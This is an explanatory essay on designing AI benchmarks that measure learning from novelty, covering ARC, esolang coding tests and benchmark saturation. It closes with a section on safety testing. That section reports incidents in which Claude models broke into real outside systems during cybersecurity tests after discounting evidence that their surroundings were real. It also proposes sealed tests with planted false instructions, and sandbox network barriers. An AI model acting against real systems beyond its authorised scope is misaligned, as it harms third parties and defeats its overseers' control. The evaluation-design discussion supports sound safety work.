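In 2019 Chollet suggested two alternatives to ARC. In the first, a developer trains a system on a known game while an independent arbiter secretly writes several variants. The variants must differ enough from the original that the simplest program able to play it perfectly would not play them perfectly, so new levels alone aren't enough. The arbiter measures how much practice the system needs to reach a set standard on each variant, and adjusts for how far the variant departs from the original. The final score is an average over many different starting games.

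For chess, the arbiter might forbid players from moving the same piece twice in a row. Suppose two programs play ordinary chess equally well, but one needs 50 games to become strong at the variant and the other needs 5,000. An ordinary chess match would rank them equal, while Chollet's test would strongly favour the first. Chollet's own example of testing a Dota 2 system on League of Legends doesn't meet his standard, because League of Legends is famous and the system's developer could have prepared for it.

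DARPA's Monopoly evaluations come close to this design because they change the rules in secret, but they compare win rates. Chollet would instead count the games a program needs to recover from a change. *Learn2Play Bench* tracks improvement across attempts. In half of its games, the characters, objects or layout change between attempts but the rules stay the same, so each attempt is more like a new level than one of Chollet's variants. Agents still tended to learn more slowly in these games, and the weaker models slowed down most.

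Chollet's scoring assumes that practice helps. Rodionov (2026), in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, tested this by giving an agent seven tutorial mazes before a scored one. The tutorials lowered the agent's score in every setting that used GPT-5.5. With GPT-5.6 Sol, they helped at one level of reasoning effort and had small, mixed effects at a higher one. A system that gets worse with practice might never reach the required standard, so a test of this kind needs a limit on practice and a rule for how to score systems that fail.

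Rodionov also ran one agent, with the same code and instructions, on the mazes, ARC-AGI-3 and a set of command-line tasks. Requiring every developer to do the same would limit how far they could tailor an agent to one test. Tailoring helps, since an agent built for ARC-AGI-3 beat the general one there without any extra facts about the games. The general agent already had the rule to restart the game after each loss, but having a script do it closed roughly 34% to 60% of the gap.

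### A teacher program that invents tasks

Chollet's other alternative is meant to avoid the slow work of writing tasks by hand. He proposed a "teacher" program that keeps learning and inventing tasks for "student" systems, because developers could reverse-engineer a fixed generator. The tasks should be new and difficult for the student but still solvable. The teacher should also draw on an outside source, such as the real world, so that its tasks stay varied.

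Language models have made parts of this idea easy to try. In *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (2025), one model proposes families of tasks to find out what another model can do. It sees its earlier proposals so that it can suggest different ones. *Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2025) had o4-mini write mathematics problems by topic, then compared two models' scores on these problems with their scores on MATH, a human-written benchmark. Scores varied more between topics on the generated problems. The paper takes this as a sign that the new problems cover a wider range, but faulty problems in some topics could have the same effect.

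*Continuous Learning from Executable Environments* (2026) checks for faulty tasks by requiring the teacher to supply a solution with each one. The system admits a task only if the solution passes the task's own test. This shows that the task is solvable, but not that it is new or that its test checks the right thing.

In another part of the same work, a model writes short Lua programs and predicts each one's output four times. The system keeps a program for training if at least one prediction is wrong. If the model has a 90% chance of being right each time, the system has a 34% chance of keeping the program (1 − 0.9⁴), compared with 94% if the model has a 50% chance. The collection therefore favours programs whose output the model often predicts wrongly. The Lua interpreter provides the correct outputs, which makes it an outside source of the kind Chollet wanted, although three sections of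 the Lua manual determine the range of programs.

These systems cover only part of Chollet's proposal. The Lua programs are practice material, and a separate examination measures what the model has learned. A language model that writes tests has also probably trained on much the same text as the model it is testing, so it is likely to write tasks that the other model has already seen in some form. Chollet proposed an outside source to address this weakness.

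### Turning a coding test into a test of learning

The coding studies suggest how to redesign a familiar benchmark. A tester who wants to measure how well an agent learns an invented programming language could start with 100 ordinary problems, such as sorting a list or counting primes.

The language should differ from Python in more than its vocabulary. A Python program can read a stored number repeatedly. Suppose that in the new language, reading a number erases it, and a command called "split" replaces a number with two copies. A Python program that compares two numbers and prints the larger would fail if translated word for word, because the comparison would erase both numbers before the program could print either. An agent that understood the language would split each number first, compare one copy of each, and print the remaining copy of the larger.

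| Decision | Rule |
|---|---|
| What is hidden | Ten such languages, by designers independent of the AI developers. The agent first sees each manual when the test begins |
| Practice allowed | The manual, 100 trial runs of code per language and three submissions per problem, with no internet access |
| What is scored | The number of trial runs the agent uses before it solves eight out of ten problems in a row |
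| What testers also report | The agent's score in Python, its score with the manual but no trial runs, its tools and its cost |
| Human comparison | The median result of programmers who each learn one language once |

The Python score separates failure to learn the language from failure to solve the problem. The score without trial runs measures the agent's head start. Suppose Agent A scores 10% without trial runs and needs 60 to reach the standard, while Agent B starts at 60% and needs 15. B may learn faster, or may already know a similar language. If B is just as fast in all ten languages, and each is unusual in a different way, familiarity becomes a less likely explanation.

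Tools need particular care because they can affect scores more than any other part of the design. GPT-5.4 solved 2.5% of the Brainfuck problems when it had to write each program in one go, and 98.8% when it could keep files and test its code. Sharma and colleagues found that it often wrote a Python program that produced the Brainfuck code. When they forbade this, it solved 29 of the 80 problems instead of 79.

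It seems better to allow such methods, because an agent can't write a working generator without understanding the language it is meant to produce. The danger is that a developer will supply the generator. Sharma and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 some general helper code, based mostly on a stronger agent's work, and its Brainfuck total rose from 12 to 64. Written advice about the same method left the total at 12. Each agent should therefore start with an empty workspace, and developers should have to use the same agent for all ten languages.

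### Why novelty tests wear out

A novelty test becomes less novel as developers use it, because they learn its format and can train on similar tasks. Sharma and Chopra expected obscure languages to resist this, since no company makes money from a model that writes Brainfuck, but companies have a reason to want a high score on any well-known benchmark. Better tools can also make a test too easy without any special training. *EsoLang-Bench* appeared in March 2026, and by June GPT-5.4 with tools had a nearly perfect score on four of its five languages, though the same model had done very badly without them.

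Each ARC test has lasted less time than the one before. ARC-AGI-1 lasted five years and ARC-AGI-2 less than two. GPT-6 Astra came close to a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 within six months, though only with the provider adapter. Faisal reports that no one has yet claimed the $700,000 grand prize for a system that can play the games offline.

ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027, according to Faisal. TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize launches ARC AGI v3* (2026) reported in March that work on it had begun, that a fifth version was planned, and that the foundation hoped to release new versions annually. If it launches on schedule, ARC-AGI-4 will have taken at least nine months to build, longer than ARC-AGI-3 remained challenging for the best model using its own memory features.

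Much of the cost is design work. ARC Prize (2026) says that human game designers handcrafted each ARC-AGI-3 environment. The studio kept only about one in three of the games it tested. Paying people to try the games was relatively cheap. If each of the 486 testers attended one session at $115, the total was about $56,000 before bonuses. By comparison, ARC Prize reports that a single run of Astra with the standard harness and no reasoning effort cost $49,791.

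Replacement tests that take less work to make tend to be less novel. Ying and colleagues can produce a game in about half an hour, but only by adapting an existing one. Replacing a test also makes progress harder to track, since 80% on one version isn't equivalent to 80% on the next. Testers can partly fix this by running some older models on the new version.

ARC-AGI-4 will also be harder to score. Faisal reports that it is aimed at invention, meaning tasks that require new ideas. A computer can check whether a grid is correct or a game is won, but a person has to judge whether an idea is new and good. The designers could avoid the cost and subjectivity of human judges by using problems with answers a computer can check, such as mathematical proofs, but they would then be testing only one kind of invention.

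### Unforeseen situations in safety testing

Developers often test a model's safety by listing dangerous situations and checking how it behaves in each. Suppose a model passes 300 scenarios drawn at random from a large collection. If it would fail 1% of the collection, its chance of passing all 300 would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The testers can therefore be fairly confident that its failure rate across the collection is below 1%, but they can't infer its failure rate in situations nobody thought to include. A developer could also train the model on the listed scenarios, which might raise its pass rate without making it safer in other situations.

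In 2026 Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published in September, concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

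Evaluators could adapt the method of the Monopoly tests by secretly making one of an agent's instructions false. They might tell an agent that it may delete any file in a folder because all the files are copies, then leave signs that some are originals. They would have to run the test in a sealed environment, and would score whether the agent noticed the signs and stopped. One of Rodionov's instructions encourages an agent to hand back control when it meets difficulty or uncertainty. He used it to raise game scores, but evaluators could measure the same behaviour as a safety property. They would need new false assumptions each time, because developers could train models to handle the old ones.

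*Automated Capability Discovery* addresses a related problem, how to find abilities that nobody thought to test for. Its scientist model keeps proposing new kinds of task, and is instructed to make them follow a standard from METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The method can reveal unexpected abilities, but only in areas that the scientist model explores, and knowing what a model can do isn't enough to predict how it will behave in a situation nobody planned for.

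Developers therefore also need safeguards that work whatever the agent does. In Rodionov's experiments, for instance, the agent's container could connect only to the internet addresses that its language model service required. Testers can check a barrier like this by trying to reach a forbidden address from inside the container before they start the agent.
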